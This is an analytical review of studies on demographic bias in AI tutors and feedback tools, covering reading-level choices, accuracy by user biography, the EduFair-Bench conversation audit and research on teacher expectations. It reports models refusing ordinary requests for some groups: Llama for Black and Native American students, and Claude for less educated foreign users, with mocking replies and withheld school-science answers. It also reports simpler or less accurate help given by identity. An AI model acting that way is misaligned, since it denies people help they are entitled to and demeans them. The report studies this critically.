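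A model may also infer a pupil's characteristics from the essay alone, but the evidence for this is limited. In the study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only 8% of essays, though about 92% of those guesses were right. Its guesses about first language were unreliable, and the study did not test race. In the feedback experiment, pupils' real characteristics had some small effects on the comments, but the effects of the added descriptions were often about ten times as large.

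Leaving out the descriptions would remove most of the difference that Tan and colleagues measured, but it would not make the feedback good. In the baseline feedback, written without a description, more than a tenth of the counted words came from the "low achiever" list, and Tan described this feedback as rather discouraging and focused on corrections. Pupils can also describe themselves. If a girl wants an AI tutor to use simpler words and tells it that she is still learning English, she may get more comments on her spelling and fewer on her argument.

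## Explanations chosen for different learners

A tutoring model often has to choose the difficulty of an explanation before it has seen any of the learner's work. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues tested whether a few words about the learner change that choice. They told nine language models to teach "a low-income student", "a Hispanic student" and so on, using 27 attributes that covered race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. All nine models date from 2024, and only GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B were tested in every experiment.

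### Choosing a text or writing one

In the choosing task, a model was given three or five explanations of the same subject, graded from easy to hard and shuffled, and picked one for the student. The texts included news articles for learners of English, mathematics problems with solutions, and expert talks pitched at levels from child to fellow expert. The researchers count over 17,000 explanations, but they apparently counted two small sets ten times, once for each random ordering, and there are about 15,300 different texts.

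In the writing task, the model wrote its own explanation of one of 207 topics, from sport to immigration. The researchers scored each explanation by averaging three reading-level formulas, which convert word and sentence length into a US school grade.

In both tasks, the model was instructed to rely on its "estimation of their abilities and experience". The attribute was the only information about the student, so a model that followed the instructions had to base its estimate on that attribute. The results therefore apply best to a tutor's first exchange with a new student, and may overstate the effect once the tutor has seen the student's work.

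### Mean Absolute Bias and Maximum Difference Bias

The researchers compared attributes within subgroups such as income or religion. If F(m, s) is the average level or grade that model m gives to students with attribute s, they rescaled it within its subgroup S:

Z(m, s) = [F(m, s) − average of F over S] / standard deviation of F over S

Two measures follow from this. Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) is the average distance from zero, and Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) is the distance between the two extremes:

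MAB = average of |Z(m, s)| over S

MDB = highest Z(m, s) in S − lowest Z(m, s) in S

Here are three invented subgroups, each with four groups of students:

| Subgroup | Average level chosen for each group | Z for each group | MAB | MDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2, 3.2, 2.8, 2.8 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 3.1, 3.1, 3.1, 2.7 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 0.87 | 2.31 |
| C | 3.02, 3.02, 2.98, 2.98 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

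In both A and B, the highest and lowest groups are 0.4 levels apart. MAB is higher in A, where the model splits the groups into two sets, and MDB is higher in B, where it treats one group differently from the rest. A developer who looked only at MAB would think B was fairer.

Subgroup C has the same scores as A, although its gap is a tenth as large, so the formulas as printed measure the pattern of a gap and not its size. They also depend on the number of groups, since a single outlier among ten groups would give a MAB of 0.60 and an MDB of 3.33. A higher score for income than for race therefore doesn't mean that poor students lose more levels than Black students do.

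### Income, disability and reversed stereotypes

Income had the highest MAB, and income and disability had the highest MDB. Sex and race had the lowest scores on both measures. Because of the rescaling, a comparison with three reference descriptions, "beginner", "average" and "expert", gives better evidence about income. In nearly all the experiments, the results for the income levels closely followed those for the three descriptions. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student using an example of friends trading apples, and to a high-income student using international business and investments.

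Some results reversed the usual stereotypes. When GPT-4o chose news articles, it picked easier ones for female students than for male students, as a stereotype would predict, but harder ones for physically disabled students than for able-bodied students. Gemini's and Llama's choices reversed the stereotypes in every subgroup. In the writing task, however, all three models wrote simpler explanations for disabled students.

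The choosing task may be a poor measure of a model's assumptions about ability, because many models also picked easier texts than expected for an "expert". In the writing task, the reading level rose in the right order across the reference descriptions, from about grade 7 for a child to grade 13 for a college student and grade 20 for an expert.

Models can also reverse human biases when advising students. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models given minimal information rated African American girls and women 0.37 points higher in college counselling than someone described only as "a student". Human counsellors tend to underestimate African American students.

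Llama refused to choose an explanation over 90% of the time for Black and Native American students and less than 20% of the time for everyone else. Weissburg and colleagues removed these refusals before calculating the scores, so the results for those two groups are based on few answers. A refusal is also a failure because the pupil gets no explanation.

Later models still showed gaps. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, repeated the choosing task for gender and ethnicity on models including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had a gender MAB of 0 when it played the student and 0.57 when it played the teacher. For GPT-4.1 mini the figure went the other way, from 0.83 to 0.07. Weissburg's group had found similar patterns in both roles, so a developer should test the role that the product will actually use. (With only two genders, the printed formula gives a MAB of exactly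 1 for any gap, however small. Mekky and colleagues must have scaled or averaged the scores in some further way.)

### When simpler text helps

Weissburg and colleagues count a shift towards either harder or easier text as harm, because a text can be too hard as well as too easy. On this view, GPT-4o harms disabled students by giving them harder articles.

Simpler text may be what some learners need. Suppose a class has ten English learners, and reading level 2 is best for seven of them and level 4 for the other three. A tutor with no information picks level 3 and misses every pupil by one level. A tutor that reacts to the label "English learner" picks level 2, which suits seven pupils and misses three by two levels. The average miss falls from 1 to 0.6, so the label helps the group overall, but the three strongest readers are worse off than they were with level 3. A tutor that first asked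 each pupil one short question might have chosen the right level for all ten.

A label describing a pupil is useful only until the tutor has better evidence, and a label such as "low-income" has no direct bearing on which words the pupil can read.

Simpler versions of a text can also leave out part of the explanation. In the easiest version of one of the news articles, readers learn that dust from a comet comes near the earth and that this is a meteor shower. Only the harder versions explain that the dust enters the atmosphere. A pupil learning English may need short sentences, but she could still follow the cause if it were written that way too. The choosing task doesn't include a version like that. The researchers also didn't measure learning, so their results can't show which students a simpler text would have helped.

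### Combined disadvantages in India and the United States

Because a real student has an income, a gender and a school history all at once, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) combined the cues in *Compounding Disadvantage*. They built profiles of 100 Indian and 100 American fictional science and engineering students. Each Indian profile gave a caste category, income, type of college, location, school board, language of schooling, gender and disability status. One described a low-income man in the General caste category who came from a big city, was schooled in English and attended an Indian Institute of Technology (IIT), one of the country's elite engineering colleges. The American profiles gave race instead of caste, and type of school instead of school board and language of schooling.

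GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B chose mathematics solutions for these students from options of different difficulty. The models also wrote explanations of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, and the researchers scored the explanations with the same reading-level formulas.

Of 928 comparisons between groups, 209 were still significant after a correction for the number of tests. Income accounted for 34 of these, more than any other attribute, and every model favoured high-income profiles with more complex explanations or harder choices. The average gaps were modest. These are for GPT-4o mini, on problems from India's engineering entrance exam:

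| Comparison | Grade level of explanations | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| High and low income, Indian profiles | 11.11 and 10.68 | 0.43 |
| High and low income, American profiles | 11.23 and 10.62 | 0.61 |
| Able-bodied and disabled, American profiles | 11.33 and 10.57 | 0.76 |

Unlike the other models, GPT-OSS wrote more complex explanations for disabled Indian students. Caste alone made no significant difference, and race rarely did. Three of the four models wrote simpler text for students schooled in Hindi or a regional language, with effect sizes between 0.14 and 0.26.

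Gupta and colleagues also state that, on one set of mathematics problems, the most complex 10% of explanations for Indian students all went to those schooled in English. Their own list of the highest-scoring explanations contradicts this, because Qwen's top two were for students schooled in Hindi or a regional language.

The paper's main claim is that the combined effect of disadvantages is larger than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if low income alone lowered an explanation by 0.5 grades and disability alone lowered it by 0.7, the separate effects would add up to a drop of 1.2 grades for a student with both. A drop of 2 grades would mean that the effects interacted.

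Some evidence suggests that income and college interact. High-income students at an IIT got explanations 1.15 grades above those for low-income students at state colleges. For GPT-4o mini, the separate gaps were 0.43 grades for income and roughly 0.34 for college (converted from the effect size), which add up to 0.77. The combined gap is larger than that sum, but the figures may come from different sets of runs, so the difference is only suggestive.

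The cost of a disability also varied with caste category:

| Caste category | Drop in grade level with a disability |
|---|---|
| Scheduled Tribes | 1.06 |
| General (the most privileged) | 0.74 |
| Other Backward Classes | 0.68 |
| Scheduled Castes | 0.54 |

These drops would be equal if the effects were additive. But the drop was smallest for the Scheduled Castes, one of the most disadvantaged categories, so the table doesn't show that each disadvantage makes the next one worse. Gupta and colleagues do not report a formal test of whether the combined gaps differ from the sum of the separate gaps.

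Explanations also varied more when profiles included more attributes, but this would happen even if the attributes' effects simply added together. The paper's headline gap of 2.55 grades is between the most privileged and most marginalised combinations, and gaps between extremes picked from many combinations tend to look large. The disadvantages clearly accumulate, but the claim that they multiply needs a better test.

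The results within the IITs are harder to excuse. Students get into an IIT through a highly competitive exam, so attending one is good evidence of ability. Yet on problems from that exam, low- and middle-income IIT students from disadvantaged castes got explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler than their privileged classmates did.

### Wrong answers and refusals

A tutor may have good reason to adjust the difficulty of an explanation, but the correct answer to a science question is the same for everyone. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) placed short biographies of imaginary users before 1,000 multiple-choice questions from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions. They instructed the models only to choose one of the listed answers and did not mention adapting to the user.

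In one experiment, the biographies differed in education and country but had the same hobbies and other details. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| User | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| Highly educated, US | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Highly educated, Iran | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Less educated, US | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
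| Less educated, Iran | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's results are the clearest sign of an interaction in any of these studies. Compared with its accuracy for the educated American, Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American and 0.7 points higher for the educated Iranian. If these effects added, Claude would have answered 92.4% of questions correctly for the less educated Iranian, instead of 69.3%. However, each figure comes from a single biography, so some detail of that text may have affected the result.

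GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed in this experiment, though it fell to between 93% and 94% with other biographies of less educated users. Llama's accuracy fell with every biography, and it was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. The extra text seems to have made Llama less accurate regardless of whom it described.

Results on the misconception questions were also mixed. Claude's accuracy fell from 78.2% with no biography to 66.2% for the less educated Iranian, while Llama's rose from 44.1% to 50.1%. When the researchers varied English proficiency instead of country, all three models were less accurate on these questions for non-native speakers.

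Claude also refused less educated foreign users more often, declining to answer 10.9% of their questions across all the experiments, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 refused the same users 0.03% of the time, and Llama 1.8%. Refusals explain part of Claude's lower accuracy, since they count as failures to answer correctly. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users, some of it in imitation broken English. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude withheld answers about anatomy and nuclear power, both ordinary topics in school science, that it gave correctly to others.

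GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies, from prompts such as "very uneducated". In the 2024 preprint, the researchers acknowledge that these caricatures may exaggerate the results. They later reported no systematic difference between invented and real biographies, but in their own results Llama answered 67% of the science questions correctly after the invented biography of an educated American and about 90% after real ones. They also had no real biographies of less educated people, for whom the comparison matters most.

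All three models date from early 2024, so the figures can't be used to judge current models. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (2025) found the problem in other models too, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, whose performance on knowledge, mathematics and programming varied with the user's stated identity.

None of these experiments shows where the behaviour came from, because both teams tested only finished models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect both the training data and preference training, which may have taught Claude to withhold an answer that a user might misunderstand. Gupta and colleagues leave the cause open.

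### What the tests can detect

Changing one attribute at a time can show whether that attribute causes a gap, but it will miss problems that appear only when attributes are combined, such as Claude's sharp drop for the less educated Iranian. Testing full profiles can reveal these problems. But 100 profiles cover only a small part of the 5,184 possible Indian ones, which makes it harder to separate the effect of one attribute from the others.

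Questions with known answers reveal errors and refusals that a reading-level score cannot, but they would not detect a tutor that answers every question correctly but gives some pupils only childish explanations. All three studies also used explicit cues and a single exchange, whereas *EduFair-Bench* (2026) follows tutors over several turns.

The reading-level formulas are the weakest part of the two studies of explanations. One of the three, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, is

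0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

An explanation with 100 words, 150 syllables and 5 sentences scores 9.9 on the Flesch-Kincaid grade scale. If an editor splits every sentence in two without changing a word, the score drops to 6.0. That 3.9-grade drop is larger than the 2.55-grade gap between explanations for the most and least privileged students in the Indian and American audit. Replacing "increases" with "decreases" could make the explanation false without changing the score.

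The other two formulas also use sentence length and word length. In Weissburg's data, all three were almost perfectly correlated, so averaging them does little to correct their shared limitations. The formulas are also made for English, but the models often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish.

Mathematics also causes problems for grade-level scoring, presumably because equations have no normal words or sentences. GPT-4o mini's explanations of 21 medium-difficulty mathematics problems for the American profiles scored from grade 1 to grade 29.

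Gupta and colleagues print two of Qwen's explanations of a physics problem in which a lamp and a capacitor are connected to a 200-volt alternating supply. The one for a wealthy IIT student scores 18.7, and the one for a poor, disabled student from a rural area scores 8.4. Both wrongly subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts for the capacitor. With alternating current, the lamp and capacitor voltages peak at different times, so the correct figure is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts.

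The explanation for the wealthy student reaches the right final answer because the last step doesn't use the wrong figure. The other explanation describes what a capacitor does and what a phase angle is, but hits the experiment's length limit before giving an answer. The ten-grade difference in their scores doesn't reflect the shared mistake, the useful definitions or the missing answer.

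## Auditing a tutor over a whole conversation

A tutor's help is spread over several messages. When a pupil makes a mistake, a good tutor notices it and asks a question that leads her to correct it, while a poor one misses it or gives away the solution. A reading-level formula can't distinguish between them. *EduFair-Bench*, published in September 2026 by researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, compares whole conversations to test whether a tutor teaches equally well whatever it knows about the pupil.

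### One simulated student, nine descriptions

The benchmark has 907 grade 9 mathematics problems, 500 grade 8 physics questions and 500 grade 8 chemistry questions. Five models acted as tutors: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, TutorRL-7B (a version of Qwen with extra training in teaching), a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-5 mini. They all taught the same simulated student, played by Llama 3.1 8B with instructions to act as a struggling, unmotivated pupil who often makes mistakes and asks for the answer. Each conversation could last up to ten turns.

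In the main experiment, only one sentence in the tutor's instructions changed. It described the pupil as female or male, as native-born or an immigrant, as having English or another language as a first language, or as coming from a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. The simulated student's instructions never changed, so it was not told to write less fluent English when the tutor's instructions gave it another first language. Any consistent difference in how the tutor taught that pupil would therefore come from the label.

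Small differences can grow over a conversation, though. A differently worded question at the start may draw a different reply from the student, which changes everything the tutor writes afterwards. A random choice of words can have the same effect, and the researchers ran only one conversation for each tutor, question and description.

### Five measures of teaching

Suppose a $40 shirt is 25% off, and a pupil answers that it now costs $15. The benchmark would score the tutor's next message on five yes-or-no measures:

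- Recognising the mistake: the tutor addresses the actual error, which is that the pupil took off 25 dollars instead of 25%. "Check your work" doesn't count.
- Leaking the answer: the tutor reveals something the pupil should have worked out, such as that the discount is $10.
- Scaffolding: the tutor sets a smaller step, such as "What is 25% of 40?", and leaves the pupil to answer it.
- Actionability: the message ends with a task that requires thought. "Does that make sense?" doesn't count.
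- Corrective tone: the tutor softens the correction, for example with "not quite" instead of "wrong".

The score for a conversation is the share of turns that got a yes. Recognition and tone count only after the pupil has made a mistake.

The tone measure rewards gentleness but doesn't penalise false praise. In one of the paper's examples, the student wrongly guesses that a state of water between liquid and gas is steam. The tutor replies "Exactly! You're on the right track", and gets full marks for tone. A tutor that gave some groups more undeserved praise, as Tan and colleagues found in written feedback, could therefore score well on it.

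### Checking the model judge

A model judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored every turn. To check its scores, three researchers in educational AI labelled 180 turns. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 among the researchers. Agreement between the judge and the researchers ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 and was lowest for scaffolding and actionability.

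This is good agreement, but it could be lower on new conversations. The researchers refined the scoring rules on 18 conversations with 180 turns, and apparently used the same conversations to check agreement.

The judge also wrongly gave credit for questions that the tutor had answered in the same message, such as when it asked why a fluid is called "supercritical" and then mentioned a critical point. The researchers argue that this error affects both groups equally and so cannot create a gap between them. That holds only if the tutor answers its own questions equally often for both groups. If it does so more often for immigrants, the judge will miss a real bias.

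The judge had instructions to ignore the pupil's background, and the conversation it read had no demographic labels. It could still have seen a name if the tutor used one.

### From paired questions to an effect size

For each question, the analysis subtracts the tutor's score under one description from its score under another, which cancels out the question's difficulty. Here are six invented pairs of scores for scaffolding. The ranks order the differences by absolute value.

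| Question | English first language | Another first language | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | +20 | 3 |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | +25 | 4 |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | −10 | 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 60% | +40 | 6 |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | −30 | 5 |
| 6 | 90% | 75% | +15 | 2 |

The ranks of the positive differences add up to W⁺ = 15, and those of the negative differences to W⁻ = 6. The effect size is the rank-biserial correlation:

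r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻) = (15 − 6) / 21 = 0.43

It is 1 if every difference favours the first group, −1 if every difference favours the second, and 0 if the two sums are equal.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test measures how likely chance is to produce a result like this. If the description made no difference, each rank would be equally likely to have a plus or a minus sign. Six signs have 64 possible combinations, and 28 of them give a gap between the sums at least as large as this one. Chance would therefore produce such a gap 44% of the time, so six pairs are far too few to show a bias.

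The researchers also describe a bootstrap to measure uncertainty. They draw 1,000 random samples of questions from the original set, with repeats allowed, calculate r for each sample, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. If the range excludes zero, they record a violation of fairness. Separately, they treat an r of at least 0.10 in either direction as big enough to matter in practice. At 0.10, one group has 55% of the total rank sum and the other has 45%.

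The correlation doesn't measure how much the teaching differed. If every difference in the table were a tenth as large, r would still be 0.43. Ties, or questions with no difference, don't lower r much because the benchmark's method ranks them lowest and then ignores them. If another 94 questions were ties, r would fall only to 0.34, even though the description had changed nothing in 94% of the conversations.

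### Which descriptions mattered most

The paper concludes that language and immigration produced larger gaps than gender and income. The three largest results support this. Averaged over the five measures and ignoring direction, DeepSeek's r in physics was 0.281 for first language and 0.216 for immigration, and GPT-5 mini's was 0.206 for first language. But the averages over all tutors and subjects, calculated from the paper's figures, support it only for language:

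| Description | Average, all five tutors | Average without DeepSeek | Largest single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.281 |
| Income | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.184 |
| Immigration | 0.097 | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Gender | 0.084 | 0.098 | 0.193 |

When DeepSeek is excluded, immigration mattered least, and income mattered as much as first language. Gupta and colleagues found that income had the most widespread effect on the complexity of explanations, so a school could not apply either audit's ranking to a different tutor.

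The aspects of teaching that varied also depended on the subject. In mathematics, the gaps were mostly in scaffolding, actionability and recognising mistakes, while tone hardly varied. In chemistry and physics, every tutor's tone varied by more than the 0.10 threshold.

It is harder to tell which language group was worse off, because the paper doesn't state which group a positive sign favours, and the signs aren't consistent between subjects. For example, whichever group got more scaffolding from DeepSeek in physics got less in chemistry. DeepSeek's largest gap, 0.632 for recognising mistakes in physics, went in the same direction in chemistry, so it looks more like a stable bias. Averages that ignore direction don't distinguish a consistent disadvantage from a series of reversals.

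### Capability and fairness

Stronger models were not clearly fairer. Each tutor had 12 average scores, one for each combination of four descriptions and three subjects. Llama exceeded 0.10 on one of them, GPT-5 mini on five, TutorRL and DeepSeek on six each, and Qwen on seven.

Llama's good result has some caveats. The paper calls it the smallest model, but Qwen and TutorRL are slightly smaller. Llama also played the student, so it was teaching a copy of itself. And a small gap doesn't necessarily mean good teaching, because a tutor that immediately gave everyone the answer would have no gap.

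GPT-5 mini's score may overstate its bias. To save money, the researchers tested it on only 30% of the questions, including 150 in physics and 150 in chemistry. Random variation produces larger values of r when there are fewer questions. By a rough calculation, if scores differ in a third of the pairs and the tutor has no bias, the average size of r would be about 0.06 with 500 questions but 0.11 with 150. All five of GPT-5 mini's scores above 0.10 were in physics or chemistry. Some are well above 0.11, so chance may not explain them all, but the same threshold isn't fair for both sample sizes.

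The number of comparisons is another problem. Five tutors, three subjects, four descriptions and five measures make 300 results. Even if every tutor were fair, about 15 of these would be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons only between the three income levels.

The printed bootstrap intervals don't help separate bias from chance, because their width depends only on the size of r throughout the tables. A smaller sample should normally give a wider interval. But for actionability and gender in mathematics, DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini both have an r of 0.033 and an interval from −0.080 to 0.146, even though DeepSeek answered 907 questions and GPT-5 mini answered 272. The intervals need to be recalculated from the conversations before anyone relies on the individual results.

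As a control, a tester could also run every question twice with the same description. Any gap between the two runs would be random, and a real bias would have to exceed it. None of the benchmark's three experiments includes this comparison.

### Names and conflicting descriptions

In the second experiment, the tutor received only a name: Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. Llama, which had seemed the fairest tutor, now showed some of the largest gaps. In physics, its average r was 0.141 between names that differed in gender, 0.173 for ethnicity and 0.205 for both. With direct descriptions, its physics values had ranged from 0.044 to 0.090.

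Most of that comparison is not like for like, because the direct descriptions never mentioned ethnicity. For gender, which appears in both experiments, switching from a description to a name raised Llama's average from 0.058 to 0.141 in physics and from 0.041 to 0.108 in mathematics, but lowered it from 0.071 to 0.052 in chemistry. This is some evidence that a test that uses only explicit cues can miss a bias. But each group had only one name, so a reaction to "Wei" would look like a reaction to Asian boys. Tan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in written feedback, where names had smaller effects than descriptions.

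The third experiment gave the student and the tutor genders that either matched or conflicted. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gap in teaching was larger when the genders conflicted. According to the paper, this suggests that contradictory information amplifies bias and that much of the bias comes from the tutor's side.

A simpler possibility is that conflicting information doesn't confuse the tutor, and the gap grows because the pupil's description and replies affect the tutor in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing the pupil as a girl leads the tutor to scaffold in 2 more turns out of 100, while the slightly different replies from a model playing a girl lead it to scaffold in 3 fewer. When the genders match, the two effects partly cancel, and girls get scaffolding in 1 fewer turn than boys. When they conflict, pupils described as girls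 but played as boys get scaffolding in 5 more turns than pupils described as boys but played as girls.

In this example, part of the gap comes from how the simulator portrays a girl. An auditor who gives the simulated student a gender or nationality risks measuring the simulator's stereotypes along with the tutor's, so it was sensible to leave the student's instructions unchanged in the main experiment.

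### Training a tutor to teach

Reinforcement learning has a model try many responses and adjusts it towards those that score highly. TutorRL's developers applied it to Qwen2.5 7B, rewarding good teaching, such as guiding a pupil without giving away the answer. Comparing the two models therefore shows what this extra training changed. The figures below average the absolute value of r over the three subjects.

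| Description | Qwen2.5 7B | TutorRL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| First language | 0.088 | 0.153 |
| Income | 0.140 | 0.078 |
| Immigration | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| Gender | 0.120 | 0.093 |

The gap for first language grew in all three subjects, and in mathematics it roughly doubled, from 0.069 to 0.144. The other three gaps shrank on average. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning moves bias around instead of removing it. That is fair, though the overall average fell from 0.113 to 0.095.

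The bias also moved between teaching behaviours. In physics, the gap in tone fell from 0.294 to 0.163, while the gap in recognising mistakes rose from 0.150 to 0.212. The recognition gap also rose in mathematics but fell in chemistry, so the average recognition gap barely changed.

A reward for good teaching in general doesn't penalise a model for teaching one group better than another, so there was no particular reason to expect the gaps to close. It is unclear why the language gap widened. The comparison covers one training run, and TutorRL recognised one language group's mistakes more often than the other's in mathematics but less often in chemistry and physics. A company that retests a model for bias after such training should include measures on which the original model did well.

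### Changing the model inside one product

Most companies choose an existing model rather than train their own. In *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested how that choice affects a real product. They ran LiveHint AI, Carnegie Learning's mathematics tutor, on several underlying models and compared how it responded to simulated students.

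This time the cues were in the students' own messages. Some stated an identity, such as "I am Spanish", while others changed American English to Indian English or added typos and slang. Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025), a guest post by Carnegie Learning's director of AI engineering, describes the results but gives no numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely than other models to switch languages, for instance to Spanish for the student who mentioned being Spanish. When a message contained typos or slang, it was also more likely to add explanations and use simpler language.

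Some of this could help. A pupil who struggles to write in English may welcome a simpler explanation, but one who types carelessly on a phone doesn't need easier mathematics. The post suggests letting students choose the language themselves.

The test is closer to classroom use than EduFair-Bench, because the tutor used the company's instructions and course material, and no one had to tell it who the pupil was. It shows that a company can change how its tutor treats pupils just by changing the underlying model. Figures for each model weren't published, so readers can't tell how large the differences were. The model named in the post has also long been superseded.

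### Simulated students and real ones

Both audits depend on simulated students, which are poor imitations of real pupils. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,900 online conversations between human tutors and middle-school pupils working on mathematics problems. At each point in a set of test conversations, a model wrote the pupil's next message, and the researchers compared it with the pupil's real message.

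| Simulated student | Same kind of reply | Same mistake, when the pupil made one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | 50% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the real pupil's behaviour | 51% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on real pupils' messages | 68% | 5% |

"Kind of reply" means, for example, answering the question, asking for information or going off topic. Prompted models also wrote too much and too neatly. Where a pupil wrote "yes", one model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." They also gave correct answers too often. This fits a study reported in *How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students* (Sparks, 2025), in which simulated students consistently outperformed real ones in mathematics and reading.

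The simple prompt, which Scarlatos and colleagues adapted from the work behind TutorRL, was the least realistic method overall. Fine-tuned models did better, but they wrote in much the same way for every pupil, whereas some real pupils wrote at length and others seemed constantly discouraged.

A simulated student in an audit only has to behave like some plausible pupil. It doesn't have to predict exactly what a particular pupil will write next, which no one can do. Differences between simulated and real pupils still matter if they change how the tutor responds. The simulated student in EduFair-Bench was always unmotivated and often asked for the answer, so the results may not apply to a keen pupil who makes a few unusual mistakes. A pupil still learning English might misunderstand the tutor's question, which a simulated student with fluent English would rarely do.

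With simulated students, a tester can repeat the same lesson with the same student under nine descriptions, which would be impossible with a real pupil, and no child is exposed to a tutor that may be biased. To make the test more realistic, a tester could take recorded conversations up to a pupil's mistake and have the tutor write only the next message under each description. This would keep real pupils' language and errors but miss any gap that builds up over several turns.

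### Whether the gaps affect learning

None of these audits measured learning. EduFair-Bench takes its 0.10 threshold from a guideline on effect sizes in psychology, and no one has shown that pupils learn less when a tutor exceeds it. Readers also can't tell from r alone whether a tutor that recognises 90% of one group's mistakes recognises 89% or 70% of another's. At 70%, a pupil who uses the tutor every day may practise many wrong methods without correction. Publishing the rates alongside r would let teachers see the size of the gap.

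A randomised trial could measure the effect on learning directly. Carnegie Learning has connected LiveHint AI to UpGrade, its platform for such trials, to compare how pupils perform with different models and prompts. If the company also compared results for pupils with different first languages, it could find out whether a model that treats them differently in a simulation causes some of them to learn less mathematics.

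## What changes when the learners are children

An adult who gets a condescending answer from a chatbot can switch to another, but a 13-year-old often has to use the AI tutor her school has picked, and she may take its answer as a fair judgement of her work. Studies of biased models measure what the models write and hardly ever how it affects the children who read it, so the argument that bias does more harm to children rests mainly on research about human teachers and on how schools work.

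### How a pupil's position differs

Bias in an AI tutor is hard for anyone to notice from a single answer. Robbie Torney, a former teacher who works for the US non-profit Common Sense Media, read behaviour plans that AI tools had written for pupils with names common among Black Americans. He said in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) that each plan looked "pretty good" to him. He saw a pattern only when he compared them as a set with those for pupils with names common among white Americans. A pupil can't make this comparison because she sees only the answers the tutor gives her. A child presumably also finds it harder than an adult to tell that an exercise is too easy for her, or to challenge a mark, though these studies did not compare children with adults.

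Children are still forming a view of their own ability, and their beliefs about themselves can affect their behaviour. In *Representation Bias of Adolescents in AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues cite research in which younger teenagers' belief in stereotypes about teenagers contributed to behaviour problems. Those beliefs did not come from a language model, so the finding shows only that stereotypes can affect behaviour at this age.

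Pupils often have no say in which tool they use, and sometimes their schools don't either. In 2026 Google turned Gemini on by default for schools that had already given pupils access to certain Gemini products. According to Common Sense Media, Google did not ask the schools first, and several administrators found out only afterwards. Common Sense Media had rated the school version of Gemini "High Risk" that January, partly because it treats an 11-year-old like a pupil in the last year of high school. The organisation also warned in its risk assessment (2026) that Gemini can assign grades without understanding the marking guide.

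Children's writing is scarce in pretraining corpora, so a model could be a poor judge of what is normal for a 13-year-old.

Schools also keep records about children. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) cites a survey in which teachers reported using AI to develop goals for individualized education programs, the plans that US schools write for pupils with disabilities. A behaviour plan written in grade 6 may be one of the first things a grade 7 teacher reads about a pupil. If a model's assumption about the pupil's name affected the plan, that assumption could influence people who never used the model.

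### How much teachers' expectations matter

Much of the concern about children rests on the idea that low expectations can hold a pupil back. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. They told teachers at a Californian elementary school that a test had identified certain pupils as likely to make rapid progress. They had actually picked these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random.

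Eight months later, the chosen pupils had gained an average of 12.2 IQ points and the others 8.4. Nearly all the difference came from the two youngest grades. In grade 1, the chosen pupils gained 27.4 points and the others 12.0. Critics replied that the IQ test was unreliable for children that young and that some of their starting scores were implausibly low.

Later research found much smaller effects. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 experiments on teacher expectations and IQ and found an average effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, or less than two IQ points. The effect was smaller if teachers already knew their pupils well when the researchers gave them the false information.

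In 2005 Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of research on teachers' expectations. They concluded that these expectations do affect pupils, but the effects are usually small and more likely to fade than to build up. They also argued that teachers' expectations predict pupils' results mainly because they are accurate. However, they found signs of much stronger effects among pupils from stigmatised groups, the ones a biased model would be most likely to underestimate.

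John Hattie's *Visible Learning* gave a much higher figure, 0.43, in 2009. Hattie pooled many kinds of studies, including some on how teachers form their expectations, so his figure is a poor estimate of how much a false expectation changes what a pupil learns. The experiments suggest that a typical pupil would lose little from one teacher's mistaken view of her.

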